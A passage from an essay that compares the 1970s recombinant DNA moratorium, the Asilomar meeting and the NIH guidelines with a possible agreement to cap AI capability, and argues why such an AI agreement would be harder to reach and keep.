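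The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its risk. Researchers would use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, and more secure laboratories for more dangerous experiments. They would still not do the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines for the research it funded. It began relaxing them within a few years, as the work continued without serious accidents. By 1982 American doctors could prescribe human insulin made by altered bacteria.

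The moratorium only delayed most of the research, as its organizers intended, and biologists gave up this broad pause as soon as they had a way to work safely. But for half a century they have kept narrow restrictions on experiments with an identifiable danger. The NIH guidelines still require special approval for giving certain microbes resistance to useful drugs or for cloning genes for very potent toxins.

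Limited AI would need a more difficult agreement, because companies expect the forbidden systems to be the most profitable. In 1974 a small group of scientists, mostly at universities and public institutes, controlled the new methods, and there was no industry to lose money. Genentech, which later developed the bacterial insulin, was founded in 1976. Berg warned in *Nature* in 2008 that it is too late for this kind of agreement once corporate scientists dominate a field.

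Biologists could also test their fears by doing safer versions of the experiments in secure laboratories. If altered bacteria died quickly outside the laboratory, that was direct evidence about the danger. AI developers can study weaker models in isolation, but they have no weakened version of superintelligence that would show how the real one behaves. The NIH could relax its rules because evidence of safety arrived within a few years. A ceiling on AI might have to last much longer before comparable evidence arrived.
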